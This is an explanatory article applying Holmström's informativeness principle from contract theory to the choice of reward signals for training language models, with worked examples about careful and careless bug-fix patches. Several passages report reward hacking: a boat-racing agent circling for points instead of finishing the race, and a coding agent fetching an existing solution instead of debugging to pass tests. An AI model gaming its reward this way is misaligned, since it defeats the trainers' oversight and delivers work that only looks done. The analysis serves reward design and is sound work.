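# Holmström's informativeness principle and the choice of evaluation signals for a training reward

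## How does training on feedback resemble paying someone whose work cannot be seen?

Holmström's informativeness principle is a result in contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how one party can pay another to act on its behalf. It applies when an employer cannot watch the work and must rely on measurements of it. According to the principle, the worker's pay should depend on a measurement if and only if that measurement adds information about what the worker did, given the measurements already used. Bengt Holmström proved this in *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), and Steven Shavell independently proved one direction at about the same time.

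People who train AI systems face a similar choice of signals. They improve a language model by scoring its outputs, and they can base the score on automatic tests, human opinions, ratings by other models or simple counts such as length. Holmström's principle may help them choose among these. Whether it applies depends on how closely training resembles employment, and the resemblance is only partial.

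### An employer, a worker and a noisy result

An employer (the "principal") pays a worker (the "agent"), who chooses an action. Economists usually call this action effort, but Holmström (2016) warns in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, against taking the word literally, since the same model covers a lawyer serving a client or a doctor treating a patient. The employer sees only a result, x = e + ε, where e is the effort and ε is everything outside the worker's control, such as market conditions or measurement error. A poor result may therefore be due to low effort or bad luck.

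Before the work starts, the employer offers a contract that pays the worker s(x) when the result is x. The employer keeps the rest, x − s(x). The worker ends up with u(s(x)) − c(e), the utility of the pay minus the cost of the effort e. The worker will choose whatever effort suits them best under the contract, so the employer cannot demand a high e and expect to get it. The worker can also walk away, so the contract has to offer at least as much expected utility as their next best job. Economists call this moral hazard, or the hidden-action problem. Holmström (1979) attributes it to the fact that a contract cannot depend on an action that nobody else can observe.

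The usual model also assumes that the worker is risk-averse, meaning they prefer a sure wage to a gamble with the same average. A flat wage spares the worker all risk but gives them no reason to work hard. Pay that depends on the result gives them a reason, but it also exposes them to luck, and the employer must compensate them for that risk. The extra expected pay the employer owes because the action is hidden is called the agency cost.

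Holmström's example is a machine repairman whose effort sets the average time until the machine breaks down. The owner earns in proportion to the time it runs. If the owner could observe the effort, the best arrangement in the paper's numerical example would be a flat wage of 1/4 and an effort of 1. When the effort is hidden, the best contract pays (1/4 + x/2)², where x is the running time, and effort falls to 1/2. The repairman then gets 1/16 if the machine breaks at once, and more than the flat wage only if it runs longer than the average for that level of effort.

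### How a language model learns from scores

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time by assigning probabilities to the possible continuations. For any given prompt, it therefore defines a probability distribution over whole outputs, called the policy. In reinforcement learning, the trainer changes this policy by repeatedly drawing a prompt from a dataset, having the model generate one or more outputs, giving each a numerical reward, and adjusting the model's parameters to make high-reward outputs more probable. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard set-up as a single-step problem in which one prompt and one output make up a complete episode, and the reward usually applies to the whole output.

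Trainers commonly add a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. Writing q for the prompt and o for the output, they look for the policy that maximises

E[r(q, o)] − β · KL(policy, starting policy)

where E is the average over the policy's outputs, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution has moved from another, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward r is only a stand-in for what people want, and a policy that chases it too hard will exploit the gaps.

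The number r can come from several kinds of signal. An *outcome check* automatically tests the final result, for example by comparing it with a known answer or by running unit tests, which are short programs that call a piece of code and check what it does. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) build such checks from real changes to public software. They split each change into the repair and its tests, restore the code to its broken state, and accept the tests only if they fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code. *Process supervision* scores the intermediate steps of a solution, such as each line of a calculation.

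A *rater judgment* is an assessment by a person or by a model that stands in for one. In the older method, people compare pairs of outputs, and a separate reward model learns to predict which they would prefer. A newer method gives a judge model a rubric, or list of criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines the basic reward as a weighted sum of the scores on the criteria. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a project on training models to do research tasks, the judge rates each criterion from 0 to 2. The project also adds rewards for citations, searches and correct format. These are *auxiliary metrics*, extra measures that are easy to compute. Other examples are length and user clicks.

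Trainers combine signals because each has a weakness. The Qwen Team considers unit tests fairly hard to fool and says they take few resources to run, but cover only a small part of what the user wants. Judge models capture more of it but are easier to exploit, while expert reviewers are reliable but far too slow for training at scale.

### Reward as pay

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) treats a reward function as an incomplete contract. A complete contract would fix the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world, and so fully align the agent's incentives with the principal's aims. Economists and lawyers have long held that such contracts are routinely impossible to write. Reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons. Designers fail to think of every circumstance, decide that covering it is not worth the engineering effort,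 or want something that no known technique can teach. The longer 2018 version of the paper describes a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points. The system learned to spin in circles around the targets that earned points and never finished the race. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that a complete contract for a language model would need the right reward for every possible pair of prompt and output.

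Incompleteness is broader than hidden action, but a narrower mapping onto the hidden-action problem follows easily from it. The policy corresponds to the worker, the soundness of its work to effort, the signals to the noisy result, and the reward function to the contract that bases pay on that result. The mapping is inexact in several places, and some of these affect whether the theorem still holds for training.

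In Holmström's model, the employer cannot see the work, whereas a trainer sees every token of the output. A coding agent, which is a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own, leaves a complete log. The Qwen Team's logs record each command, file inspection, test run and edit behind a patch. But tests of the final code cannot establish whether the patch was sound and honestly made, and this is the hidden part. In about 4 percent of the runs the team analysed, the agent fetched the existing solution instead of debugging. Those runs passed the tests 72 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for all runs. An automated review of the logs caught them, so "hidden" here means hard or laborious to judge, and better tools can reveal more of the agent's action.

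*Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes an agent's hidden characteristics, which the principal does not know at the outset, from its hidden actions, which the principal cannot verify after the contract is in place. A trainer who scores outputs one by one faces the problem of hidden actions, while a company choosing among finished models mostly faces that of hidden characteristics.

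Workers shirk because effort is unpleasant, but a language model need not have any comparable reason to. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call it a seemingly critical difference that human agents come with their own utility functions, while the designer sets an AI's goal. But they argue that the conflict returns as soon as the stated reward differs from what the designer wants, because the system can then earn a high reward in ways that harm the designer's interests. Carelessness persists if careless outputs are common in the starting policy and score nearly as well as careful ones. The KL penalty acts a little like a cost of effort, since a policy that starts out mostly careless has to move far from its starting point to become careful.

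In Holmström's model, a contract must offer a worker at least as much utility as they would get by refusing the job, but a policy cannot refuse training. Adding ten points to the reward for every output leaves the best policy unchanged because only the differences between outputs matter, whereas a raise would make a worker better off. The trainer also gives up nothing by giving a higher reward. An employer values information because it reduces the extra pay needed to make a worker bear risk, so information must be valuable in training for a different reason.

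Finally, the analogy is loose because pay and reward affect behavior differently. A worker reads the contract, works out what it rewards, chooses how much effort to make and is then compensated. In training, the reward arrives after the output and alters the policy that produced it. In Lambert's words, training "shifts parameters to make good tokens more likely". The policy does not need to predict the reward or want it. If careless outputs keep scoring well, training makes carelessness more common without anyone having chosen it.

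Some researchers apply the economics more literally. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reviews work on how a client should pay an outside firm to train a classifier when the client cannot see the firm's effort. It also reviews experiments in which language models play both employer and worker. In both cases the contract pays an agent who chooses costly effort, as in the textbook, whereas a training reward shares only the structure of such a contract.

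### Objective terms and evidence terms

In the repairman's case, the owner's goal and the repairman's pay are separate functions. The owner wants running time net of wages, and the contract is just a means of getting it. A training reward both defines what counts as a good output and pushes the model towards producing one, so its parts can be there for different reasons.

Running time earns the owner money and is also a sign of the repairman's effort. Suppose the owner can also find out which component failed, and that some components are beyond the repairman's control. This information earns the owner nothing directly, but it improves the contract. Under the optimal terms in Holmstrom's paper, the owner pays the repairman more for the same running time when the fault was outside his control.

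An *objective term* is a part of the reward that the designer includes because they value the thing it measures. An *evidence term* is a part they include because it indicates something else they value. The same metric can be either. A length penalty is an objective term for a company whose users want short replies, but an evidence term for a designer who does not mind length itself and has noticed that padded answers tend to be long. The two are easy to confuse because they look identical in code, where each is a number in a sum.

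*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics for grading research reports, using a reward that combines an objective term with evidence about quality. A rubric earns reward for ranking the report that people preferred above the one they rejected, loses a point if its format is invalid, and receives a quality score from a judge model. The format penalty is most naturally an objective term, since the software that applies the rubric cannot use a malformed one. The judge's score is evidence about quality. The researchers treat it as an auxiliary signal and note that only the ranking part rests directly on human comparisons.

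The informativeness principle applies only to reward terms that serve as evidence. Designers can use it to determine whether length reveals any padding that the other signals miss, but whether brevity itself matters depends on their aims, not on probabilities.

### A bug fix, careful or careless

In an invented example, a language model receives a bug report and writes a patch. It can work carefully, by finding and repairing the cause of the bug, or carelessly, by changing whatever makes the symptom go away. The trainer wants careful work but cannot verify directly which the model did, so the trainer uses unit tests and a code reviewer's assessment as evidence.

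| | Careful patch | Careless patch |
|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Reviewer approves | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Tests pass, reviewer approves | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Tests pass, reviewer rejects | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Tests fail, reviewer approves | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Tests fail, reviewer rejects | 0.06 | 0.30 |

The lower four rows come from multiplying the two signals' probabilities, because the example assumes that the signals are independent given the action. Among careful patches, for instance, the reviewer approves 70 percent whether or not the tests passed. The signals are still correlated across a mixed batch, because careful patches are more likely both to pass the tests and to be approved. If half the patches are careful, 60 percent of the batch passes the tests and the reviewer approves 60 percent, but 38 percent gets both, slightly more than the 36 percent that independent signals would give.

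Neither signal reliably shows how much care was taken. The tests fail one in five careful patches and pass two in five careless ones. Some of the careless patches that pass may be correct, since the action is the care taken, not the correctness of the patch.

If passing the tests earns one point, a careful patch earns 0.8 on average and a careless one 0.4, so training on the tests alone already favours care. The reviewer's approval also favours care, but more weakly, and a human reviewer costs more than a test run. Approval rates alone cannot show whether the reviewer is worth adding. A reviewer who copied the test result would have approval rates of 0.8 and 0.4, better than those of the reviewer in the table, but would add no information beyond the tests.

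## What does the informativeness principle say, and why is it true?

To decide whether the reviewer is worth adding to the tests, an employer has to compare the best contract that uses the tests alone with the best one that uses both. Holmström proved the informativeness principle by making this comparison for signals in general.

### The employer's problem

The employer picks a pay schedule s(x) and an action a to maximise the expected value of x − s(x). The worker must be willing to accept the contract and must prefer a to every other action under it. Holmström lets the employer be risk-averse too, but the argument is easier to follow if the employer cares only about the expected value.

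The algebra is shortest when the worker has just two possible actions, the case Holmström uses in his Nobel lecture. Careful work (H, for high effort) costs the worker c more than careless work (L). A result x has probability f_H(x) under careful work and f_L(x) under careless work. An employer who wants careful work minimises expected pay, the sum of f_H(x)·s(x) over all results, subject to

- acceptance: Σ f_H(x)·u(s(x)) ≥ ū
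- incentive: Σ [f_H(x) − f_L(x)]·u(s(x)) ≥ c

where ū is the utility of the worker's next best job plus the cost of careful work.

Let λ and μ be the amounts the employer would save if the acceptance and incentive constraints, respectively, were one unit looser. Raising pay slightly at a single result x adds f_H(x) to expected pay for each unit of the raise. It also gives the worker more utility, at the rate u′(s(x)), which is worth λ·f_H(x)·u′(s(x)) through the acceptance constraint and μ·[f_H(x) − f_L(x)]·u′(s(x)) through the incentive constraint. At the best contract the cost and the benefit balance for every x, so

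1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ·[1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)]

A risk-averse worker gets less from each extra unit of pay as pay rises. The left-hand side therefore rises with pay, so results with a larger right-hand side are paid more. The multiplier μ must be positive, because with μ = 0 the rule would give a flat wage, and a worker on a flat wage would choose the careless action, which takes less effort.

When effort can vary continuously, Holmström's rule has the same form, but with f_a(x, a)/f(x, a) in place of the bracket. This ratio is the proportional rate at which the probability of x rises with effort. Holmström derives the rule by requiring only that a small change in effort would not benefit the worker. Stole (1993), in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, calls this shortcut logically invalid without further assumptions. The two-action version of the rule does not need the shortcut.

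### Why pay looks like an inference

The result x affects pay only through the likelihood ratio f_L(x)/f_H(x), which is the result's probability under careless work divided by its probability under careful work. If the ratio is above 1, the result is evidence of carelessness, and the worker gets less than the wage λ alone would give. If it is below 1, the worker gets more than that wage.

The worker can therefore earn less for a result that is better for the employer. In an example from Stole, high effort produces low, medium and high output with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and low effort produces them with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The ratios of the low-effort to the high-effort probabilities are 1.25, 4 and 0.2. Medium output is the strongest evidence of low effort, so the worker earns the least for it.

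Pay follows the evidence, which is odd because the employer has nothing to find out. The contract makes careful work the worker's best choice, so the employer already knows the worker was careful. A bad result must therefore be bad luck, yet the employer still cuts the pay. Holmström admits in a footnote that reading the rule as an inference "is not quite accurate", though he thinks this reading corresponds well to how people reason in practice.

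The ratio measures how much a penalty deters carelessness for each unit of harm it does to a careful worker. If the employer takes one unit of utility from the worker whenever x occurs, a careful worker loses f_H(x) on average and a careless worker loses f_L(x). The employer has to make up for the harm to a careful worker to keep them, and so puts the heaviest penalties where the ratio is highest.

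This also explains why the employer has to keep to the contract. As Stole points out, once the work is done, both sides would usually gain by replacing the risky pay with a sure wage. But a worker who expected that would have no reason to be careful.

### What careful work costs when only the tests count

The cost of hiding the action has a simple formula if the worker's utility is the square root of pay. In that case 1/u′ equals 2√s, so the pay rule sets the worker's utility directly. Write R for the likelihood ratio, careless over careful, and V for its variance under careful work. R averages 1 under careful work, because the careless probabilities add up to 1. Solving the two constraints gives

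√s = ū + (c/V)·(1 − R)

Expected pay is the average of the square of √s, which is ū² + c²/V. An employer who could verify careful work would pay a flat ū², so the agency cost is c²/V, provided that the formula never makes √s negative. Careful work therefore costs the employer less when the signal's likelihood ratio varies more.

In the invented bug-fix example, suppose for now that a paid worker writes the patch. Another job would give this worker a utility of 2. Careful work reduces the worker's utility by 1, and careless work doesn't reduce it. Then ū is 3, and if the employer could verify care, a flat wage of 9 would be enough.

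Suppose the contract uses only the tests. A pass has a ratio of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and a failure has a ratio of 0.6/0.2 = 3. The variance is 0.8 × 0.5² + 0.2 × 2² = 1. The best contract gives a utility of 3.5 for a pass and 1 for a failure, which means paying 12.25 and 1. Expected pay is 10, so the agency cost is 1. After the cost of care, a careful worker gets 0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 1 − 1 = 2. A careless worker also gets 0.4 × 3.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2, so the contract gives just enough incentive to take care.

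### When a signal is informative

If the employer also observes a second signal y, the same derivation applies to the probability f(x, y; a) of seeing x and y together. Pay should then depend on y exactly when the likelihood ratio does. The ratio does not depend on y when

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y)·h(x, a)

Here the action appears only in h, which does not contain y, and g cancels when one action's probability is divided by the other's. This means that, given x, the probability of y is the same whatever the worker did. Statisticians then call x a sufficient statistic for the pair.

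Holmström calls y informative if the probabilities do not factor in this way, and valuable if a contract that uses it can make both the employer and the worker strictly better off. The principle is that a signal is valuable if and only if it is informative.

Car insurance illustrates the condition. The insurer cannot see how carefully a customer drives, but it can see whether there was an accident and how large the loss was. Suppose that care changes the chance of an accident but not the amount of damage when one happens. If, say, careful drivers have an accident 5 percent of the time and careless ones 10 percent, a careless driver is twice as likely to have an accident of any given size, so the ratio is 2 whether the damage comes to 500 or 50,000. The size of the loss adds no information about care once the insurer knows there was an accident, so a risk-neutral insurer should charge a fixed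 deductible and cover the rest. If care also made accidents less severe, the size of the loss would be informative, and the amount the driver pays could vary with it.

### Why an uninformative signal is worthless

Suppose an employer uses the tests alone but tosses a coin after every pass, paying 16 for heads and 9 for tails. The worker's utility is 4 or 3, for an average of 3.5. The coin toss costs the employer 12.5 on average, but a sure payment of 12.25 would give the worker the same utility. Removing the coin doesn't change the worker's incentives, because careful and careless workers are equally likely to get heads.

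Holmström's proof shows how to remove any uninformative signal y from a contract s(x, y). The new contract depends only on x. For each x, it pays a fixed amount whose utility equals the worker's average utility over the values of y under the old contract. Since y is uninformative, this average is the same for every action. The worker is therefore as well off as before under every action, and makes the same choice. A risk-averse worker accepts a sure payment smaller than the average of a gamble, so the employer pays no more on average than before, and pays less if the old contract varied with y.

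The argument holds only if the action does not affect the probability of y once x is known. If careless work made some value of y more likely, averaging over y would also remove part of the penalty for carelessness.

### Why an informative signal always helps

The probability that a careful worker's patch fails the tests but the reviewer approves it is 0.14, and the probability that it fails and the reviewer rejects it is 0.06. For a careless worker, both probabilities are 0.30. The employer could change the tests-only contract to reward approval slightly when a patch fails, adding 0.1 to the worker's utility if the reviewer approves the patch and subtracting 0.233 if the reviewer rejects it.

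For a careful worker the gains and losses cancel, since 0.14 × 0.1 equals 0.06 × 0.233. A careless worker is rejected far more often and loses 0.04 on average. The added risk raises expected pay by less than 0.005.

Careful work is now better for the worker by 0.04, a margin the employer does not need. The employer can use it up by making pay depend less on the tests. The worker then earns 12.11 for a pass instead of 12.25. For a failure, the worker earns 1.39 with approval or 0.72 without it, instead of 1. The worker is as well off as before and still has just enough reason to be careful, but expected pay drops from 10 to 9.93.

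The improvement works because a small adjustment's effect on incentives grows in proportion to its size, while the cost of the risk it adds grows with the square of its size. Halving the adjustment halves the incentive but quarters the cost of the risk, so the gain from a small enough adjustment is always larger than the cost.

The general proof uses the same step. Under the old contract, pay at a given x is the same for every y. Since y is informative, some of its values are relatively more likely under higher effort. The employer raises pay slightly for those values and lowers it for the rest, keeping average pay at that x unchanged. To a first approximation, this leaves both sides as well off as before, but it strengthens the worker's incentive, which benefits the employer because μ is positive. The employer can repeat the change over a range of results and pass part of the gain to the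 worker, which leaves both better off.

Shavell also proved this half of the theorem, though Holmström notes that he did so without the same notion of informativeness. In *Risk Sharing and Incentives in the Principal and Agent Relationship*, Shavell (1979) compares the best fee schedules when the employer knows only the outcome with the best schedules when the employer also has imperfect information about the worker's activity. Holmström also notes that Frøystein Gjesdal used the small-adjustment argument in 1976 for signals independent of the result.

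### What the reviewer saves

The small adjustment shows that the reviewer helps. To find out how much, the employer needs the best contract that uses both signals.

| | Probability if careful | Careless-to-careful ratio | Pay, tests only | Pay, tests and reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests pass, reviewer approves | 0.56 | 0.36 | 12.25 | 12.01 |
| Tests pass, reviewer rejects | 0.24 | 0.83 | 12.25 | 9.74 |
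| Tests fail, reviewer approves | 0.14 | 2.14 | 1.00 | 4.72 |
| Tests fail, reviewer rejects | 0.06 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Expected pay if careful | | | 10.00 | 9.72 |

V rises from 1 to 1.381, so the agency cost falls by 28 percent, from 1 to 0.724. Most of the benefit comes from distinguishing between failed patches. Without the reviewer, the one careful patch in five that fails earns almost nothing. With the reviewer, most of these patches are approved and earn 4.72. The lowest pay goes to patches that fail without approval, which careful workers produce only 6 percent of the time.

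Suppose the employer replaces the reviewer with one who reads the test result and misreports it 10 percent of the time. The new reviewer approves 74 percent of careful patches and 42 percent of careless ones, a wider gap than the real reviewer's. But the likelihood ratio is still 0.5 for every pass and 3 for every failure, whatever the new reviewer reports. V stays at 1 and the employer saves nothing. In *Module 3*, a set of teaching slides on agency models, Jiang uses the same kind of signal, the result plus random noise, as the standard example of one that adds nothing.

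### Signals about luck

The reviewer's assessment is evidence about the worker's care. A signal can also be informative by providing evidence about luck, even if the worker can't influence the signal. An employer who sees a poor result and learns that conditions were bad has less reason to attribute the result to the worker. Holmström points out in his Nobel lecture that the condition covers both kinds of signal.

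Suppose the test machine breaks down for one patch in ten, and every patch fails when it does. Breakdowns are equally common for careful and careless work, so a log of them is uninformative about care on its own but useful when combined with the test results. Ten percent of careful patches and 50 percent of careless ones fail without a breakdown, a ratio of 5. A failure during a breakdown has a ratio of 1 and earns the flat wage of 9. With the log, V is 1.8 and the agency cost falls by 44 percent, more than the reviewer saves.

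Holmström gives an example in which a natural disaster destroys farm workers' crop. Their pay should not depend on the lost harvest beyond ordinary risk-sharing. The results of other workers in the same conditions can also help separate luck from effort.

His machine repairman shows the same effect with continuous effort. The running time x follows an exponential distribution with mean a, the repairman's effort. Effort costs him a² and pay gives him a utility of 2√s. For this distribution f_a/f is (x − a)/a², and 1/u′ is √s, so the pay rule becomes

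√s(x) = λ + μ·(x − a)/a²

Under this contract, one more unit of effort raises the repairman's expected utility from pay by 2μ/a² and his disutility from effort by 2a. He chooses the effort at which the two are equal, so μ = a³ and s(x) = [λ + a(x − a)]².

Average pay is λ² + a⁴, where a⁴ is the agency cost. Holmström sets λ to ½, which is also the weight on the repairman's utility when it is added to the owner's profit. This total is highest when 4a³ + 2λa = 1, which gives a hidden effort of ½. If the owner could observe effort, there would be no agency cost and the condition would become 2λa = 1, which gives an effort of 1. The total is 3/4 with observed effort and 9/16 with hidden effort.

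We can now add back the component outside the repairman's control, which lasts k on average. The machine stops when either component fails. If nobody can tell which one failed, inducing effort a requires μ = a³(1 + a/k)². If the owner can tell, μ = a³(1 + a/k) is enough. The agency cost is aμ, so knowing which component failed divides it by 1 + a/k.

With k = ½, chosen here for round numbers, and effort and λ held at ½, the owner pays 4x² without a diagnosis. With a diagnosis, the owner pays x² if the repairman's component failed and (x + ½)² if the other one did. The diagnosis halves the agency cost, from 1/4 to 1/8. Without it, pay has to rise steeply with running time to motivate the repairman, although much of the variation in running time has nothing to do with him.

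### Noise, cost and simple contracts

Holmström argues that even a very noisy signal can do more good than harm. Using it makes pay more random, but the employer can always make pay depend on the signal so slightly that the added risk is negligible. He concludes in his 1979 paper that even the most casual supervision can benefit both parties.

But the benefit may be tiny. If the reviewer approved 51 percent of careful patches and 50 percent of careless ones, adding the reviewer to the tests would reduce the agency cost by less than a tenth of one percent. The theorem also assumes the signal is free to obtain and to write into the contract. In the bug-fix example, even the original reviewer is not worth hiring for every patch if a review costs more than 0.28.

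An employer can get most of the benefit of a signal without collecting it every time. Holmström observes that a signal stays informative if the employer collects it only after a bad result, or only at random. If the reviewer checks only patches that fail the tests, the agency cost falls by 25.5 percent, compared with 27.6 percent when the reviewer checks every patch. When the worker is careful, this takes one-fifth as many reviews. Holmström also shows that a contract can improve on one that ignores the signal by sorting the signal's values into two groups, and he suggests this as a reason why simple two-level contracts are common.

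Holmström warns that if the employer considers only a limited class of contracts, such as linear ones, an informative signal may not improve any of them. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all careful patches are long, whether or not they pass the tests. Among careless patches, 80 percent of those that pass and 30 percent of those that fail are long, so that half of careless patches are long overall. Adding a fixed amount of utility for short patches then gives no incentive for care, because careful and careless workers earn it equally often. A contract that treats length differently after a pass and after a failure would cut the agency cost by 26 percent.

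The theorem also does not rank informative signals. Holmström thought a signal would be worth more the more it made f_a/f vary, but he found this hard to formalise. He believed general comparisons would have to rely on an older criterion from the statistician David Blackwell, which ranks one signal above another if adding noise to the first could produce the second. Many pairs of signals cannot be ranked this way.

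Later work confirmed that the value of a set of signals depends on how much its likelihood ratio varies. Kim (1995), in *Efficiency of an Information System in an Agency Model*, shows that one set of signals is better than another if its likelihood ratio has the same average but is more spread out. This criterion ranks more cases than Blackwell's or Holmström's. Chen (2025) derives rankings that do not depend on the shortcut Stole criticises.

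*Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (Xia, 2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for one performance measure to be at least as cheap as another, whatever the worker's costs and taste for money. Each way of tying a payment between 0 and 1 to what a measure shows produces a pattern of expected payments, one for each true outcome. The first measure must be able to reproduce every pattern that the second can produce. The result requires that the worker's action does not change their attitude to risk.

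## How much weight should an informative signal get?

An informative signal belongs in a worker's pay, but the informativeness principle does not determine how much weight it should get. Banker and Datar (1989), in *Sensitivity, Precision, and Linear Aggregation of Signals for Performance Evaluation*, derived the weights for contracts that add several signals into a single score. Under their conditions, the weight on each independent signal should be proportional to its sensitivity times its precision. Sensitivity is how much the signal rises on average when the worker's action improves by one unit. Precision is one divided by the variance of the signal's noise.

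### Sensitivity times precision

Suppose one more unit of care raises a first signal by 1 and a second by 2, and that their noise variances are 1 and 8. Dividing each increase by its signal's noise variance gives weights of 1/1 = 1 and 2/8 = 1/4. The second signal therefore gets a quarter of the first's weight, even though it responds twice as strongly to care.

The formula comes straight out of the pay rule, in which pay depends on the results only through f_a/f. For independent signals with normally distributed noise,

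f_a/f = Σ bᵢ·(xᵢ − mᵢ)/vᵢ

where bᵢ is the sensitivity of signal i, mᵢ its expected value under the action the employer wants, and vᵢ its noise variance. The repairman's ratio, (x − a)/a², has the same form, since his running time has a sensitivity of 1 and a variance of a². Only the score has to be a weighted sum. Pay can rise with the score along a curve, whose shape depends on how the worker feels about risk.

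An employer can waste a good signal by weighting it poorly. To create a given incentive, the employer has to scale the score until one more unit of care raises the worker's pay by the right amount, and this scales the noise too. The risk the worker bears for a given incentive is therefore proportional to the score's variance divided by the square of its sensitivity to care.

| Weights on the two signals | Sensitivity of the score | Variance of the score | Variance per unit of incentive |
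|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 (first signal only) | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 1 (equal) | 3 | 9 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 2 (by sensitivity) | 5 | 33 | 1.32 |
| 4 and 1 (sensitivity × precision) | 6 | 24 | 0.67 |

With equal weights, the employer gains nothing from the second signal, and weighting by sensitivity alone is worse than ignoring it. The right weights cut the risk by a third.

The 4-to-1 ratio also depends on the units of measurement. If the employer first rescales both signals to a noise variance of 1, the second signal's sensitivity becomes 2/√8, or about 0.71, and its weight is also about 0.71, compared with 1 for the first signal. So the second signal matters more to the score than the raw weights suggest.

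Giving each signal a fixed weight restricts the contract. In the bug-fix example, the best contract gives the worker 0.34 more units of utility for the reviewer's approval if the tests pass and 2.07 more if they fail, so no single weight on approval can match it. The example has only two actions, and they are far apart, so the likelihood ratios of the two signals multiply, and approval matters most when the tests have already made carelessness look likely. A weighted sum comes close to the best contract only when the actions the employer wants to distinguish are similar.

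### Subtracting luck

The simple formula assumes that the signals' noise is independent. When two signals share some of their noise, the employer can use one to remove some of that noise from the other, which is why a signal about luck gets weight.

Suppose a worker's score is the sum of their action, the easiness of the task and some random noise. Easiness has a variance of 4 and the noise a variance of 1, so the score has a variance of 5 for any given action. The employer also has a measure of easiness, with an error variance of 1. Subtracting k times this measure from the score leaves a variance of

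4(1 − k)² + 1 + k²

which is smallest at k = 0.8, where it equals 1.8. The measure of easiness has zero sensitivity, so sensitivity times precision would give it no weight, but its best weight is −0.8. Workers earn less for the same score when the task looks easy.

The employer should not subtract the whole measure, because part of it is error. Subtracting all of it leaves a variance of 2, and subtracting k times the measure makes the score noisier than subtracting nothing if k is above 1.6. If the error variance were 16, the best k would be only 0.2, and the lowest possible variance would be 4.2. In training, subtracting a baseline from the reward also removes noise.

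A signal can get a negative weight even when the worker's action raises it. Suppose the second measure is the score of a colleague who faces the same task, and the worker's care also helps the colleague. If one unit of care raises the colleague's score by 0.5, and the variances are as before, the best weight on that score is −0.5, because the score is still more informative about the task than about the worker. If care raises it by 0.8, the best weight is zero, and above 0.8 the weight is positive. At 0.8, the expected value of the colleague's score, given the worker's own, does not depend on the worker's care, so the worker's own score is a sufficient statistic for the pair.

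The general method for setting the weights is standard in statistics. *Aggregation and Measurement Errors in Performance Evaluation* (2004) points out that in the common model with linear contracts, exponential utility and normal noise, the best proxy for the hidden act is the generalised least squares estimator. This estimator gives less weight to noisier observations and corrects for noise that observations share.

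Firms filter luck out of pay less than the theory would suggest. One way to do so is relative performance evaluation, in which a manager's pay depends on results compared with those of similar firms. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2018), in *Does improved information improve incentives?*, find very little evidence of it for rank-and-file managers and only modest evidence for chief executives. Some economists take this as a sign that executives have too much influence over their own pay. *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (2014), an earlier version of the paper, lists more innocent explanations. A worker's outside offers may rise and fall with the economy, so pay that does the same saves the firm from renegotiating. Tying pay to the industry's fortunes can also encourage a chief executive to choose the right exposure to that industry. The simple model leaves out both of these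 reasons for letting pay vary with luck.

### Ranking sets of signals

An employer may have to choose between whole sets of signals. In the bug-fix example, suppose the employer can add either the reviewer or the log of machine breakdowns to the tests, but not both. For a worker with square-root utility, adding the log saves the employer more.

That ranking need not hold for every worker. Kim's criterion, under which the better set has the more spread-out likelihood ratio, cannot rank the two because neither distribution is simply a more spread-out version of the other. The reviewer provides stronger evidence of care, since a patch that passes and wins approval has a ratio of 0.36, while the lowest ratio with the log is 0.5. The log more often provides strong evidence of carelessness, since a ratio of 5 occurs for 10 percent of careful patches with the log and 6 percent with the reviewer.

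The choice reverses if the worker does not mind risk but cannot receive less than zero, a restriction economists call limited liability. Demougin and Fluet (1998), in *Mechanism Sufficient Statistic in the Risk-Neutral Agency Problem*, show that the best contract then divides results into pass and fail, paying a bonus for those that most strongly indicate effort and the same fixed amount for all others. Their theorem covers continuous effort, but the logic carries over to the two-action example. If care costs the worker 1 and the worker's next best option is worth zero, the bonus on the tests alone is 2.5, and a careful worker earns it 80 percent of the time.

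| Signals | Agency cost, risk-averse worker | Expected pay, risk-neutral worker with limited liability |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Tests and reviewer | 0.72 | 1.56 |
| Tests and breakdown log | 0.56 | 2.00 |

The log is now worth nothing, because it only helps to interpret failures, and every failure already earns zero. The reviewer adds value only for patches that pass. When the worker was risk-averse, reviewing failures alone captured nearly all of the reviewer's value, but here it captures none. Where to spend a limited review budget therefore depends on whether the employer can lower pay further when a patch fails.

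Demougin and Fluet give a similar example with n independent checks. The number of checks passed can be a sufficient statistic for effort, yet the best contract pays the bonus only for passing all n and otherwise ignores the number. In an invented case with three checks, a careful worker passes each one 90 percent of the time and a careless worker 70 percent. The careful worker then earns the bonus 73 percent of the time and the careless one 34 percent, and expected pay is 1.89 times the cost of care. With a bonus based on one check, expected pay would be 4.5 times that cost. Demougin and Fluet note that a demanding standard need not mean that the worker usually misses the bonus.

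Because only one event matters in their model, they can rank all sets of signals by a single number, the proportional rate at which extra effort raises the chance of the bonus. The ranking is complete only for a given level of effort, because one set of signals can be cheaper for inducing moderate effort and another for inducing high effort. In general, no such number exists for risk-averse workers. *Auditing Policies and Information Systems in Principal-Agent Analysis* points out that Kim's criterion can seldom rank the sets of signals that different auditing policies produce. A finer comparison of the likelihood ratios can often rank them, but it requires an extra assumption about the worker's utility function.

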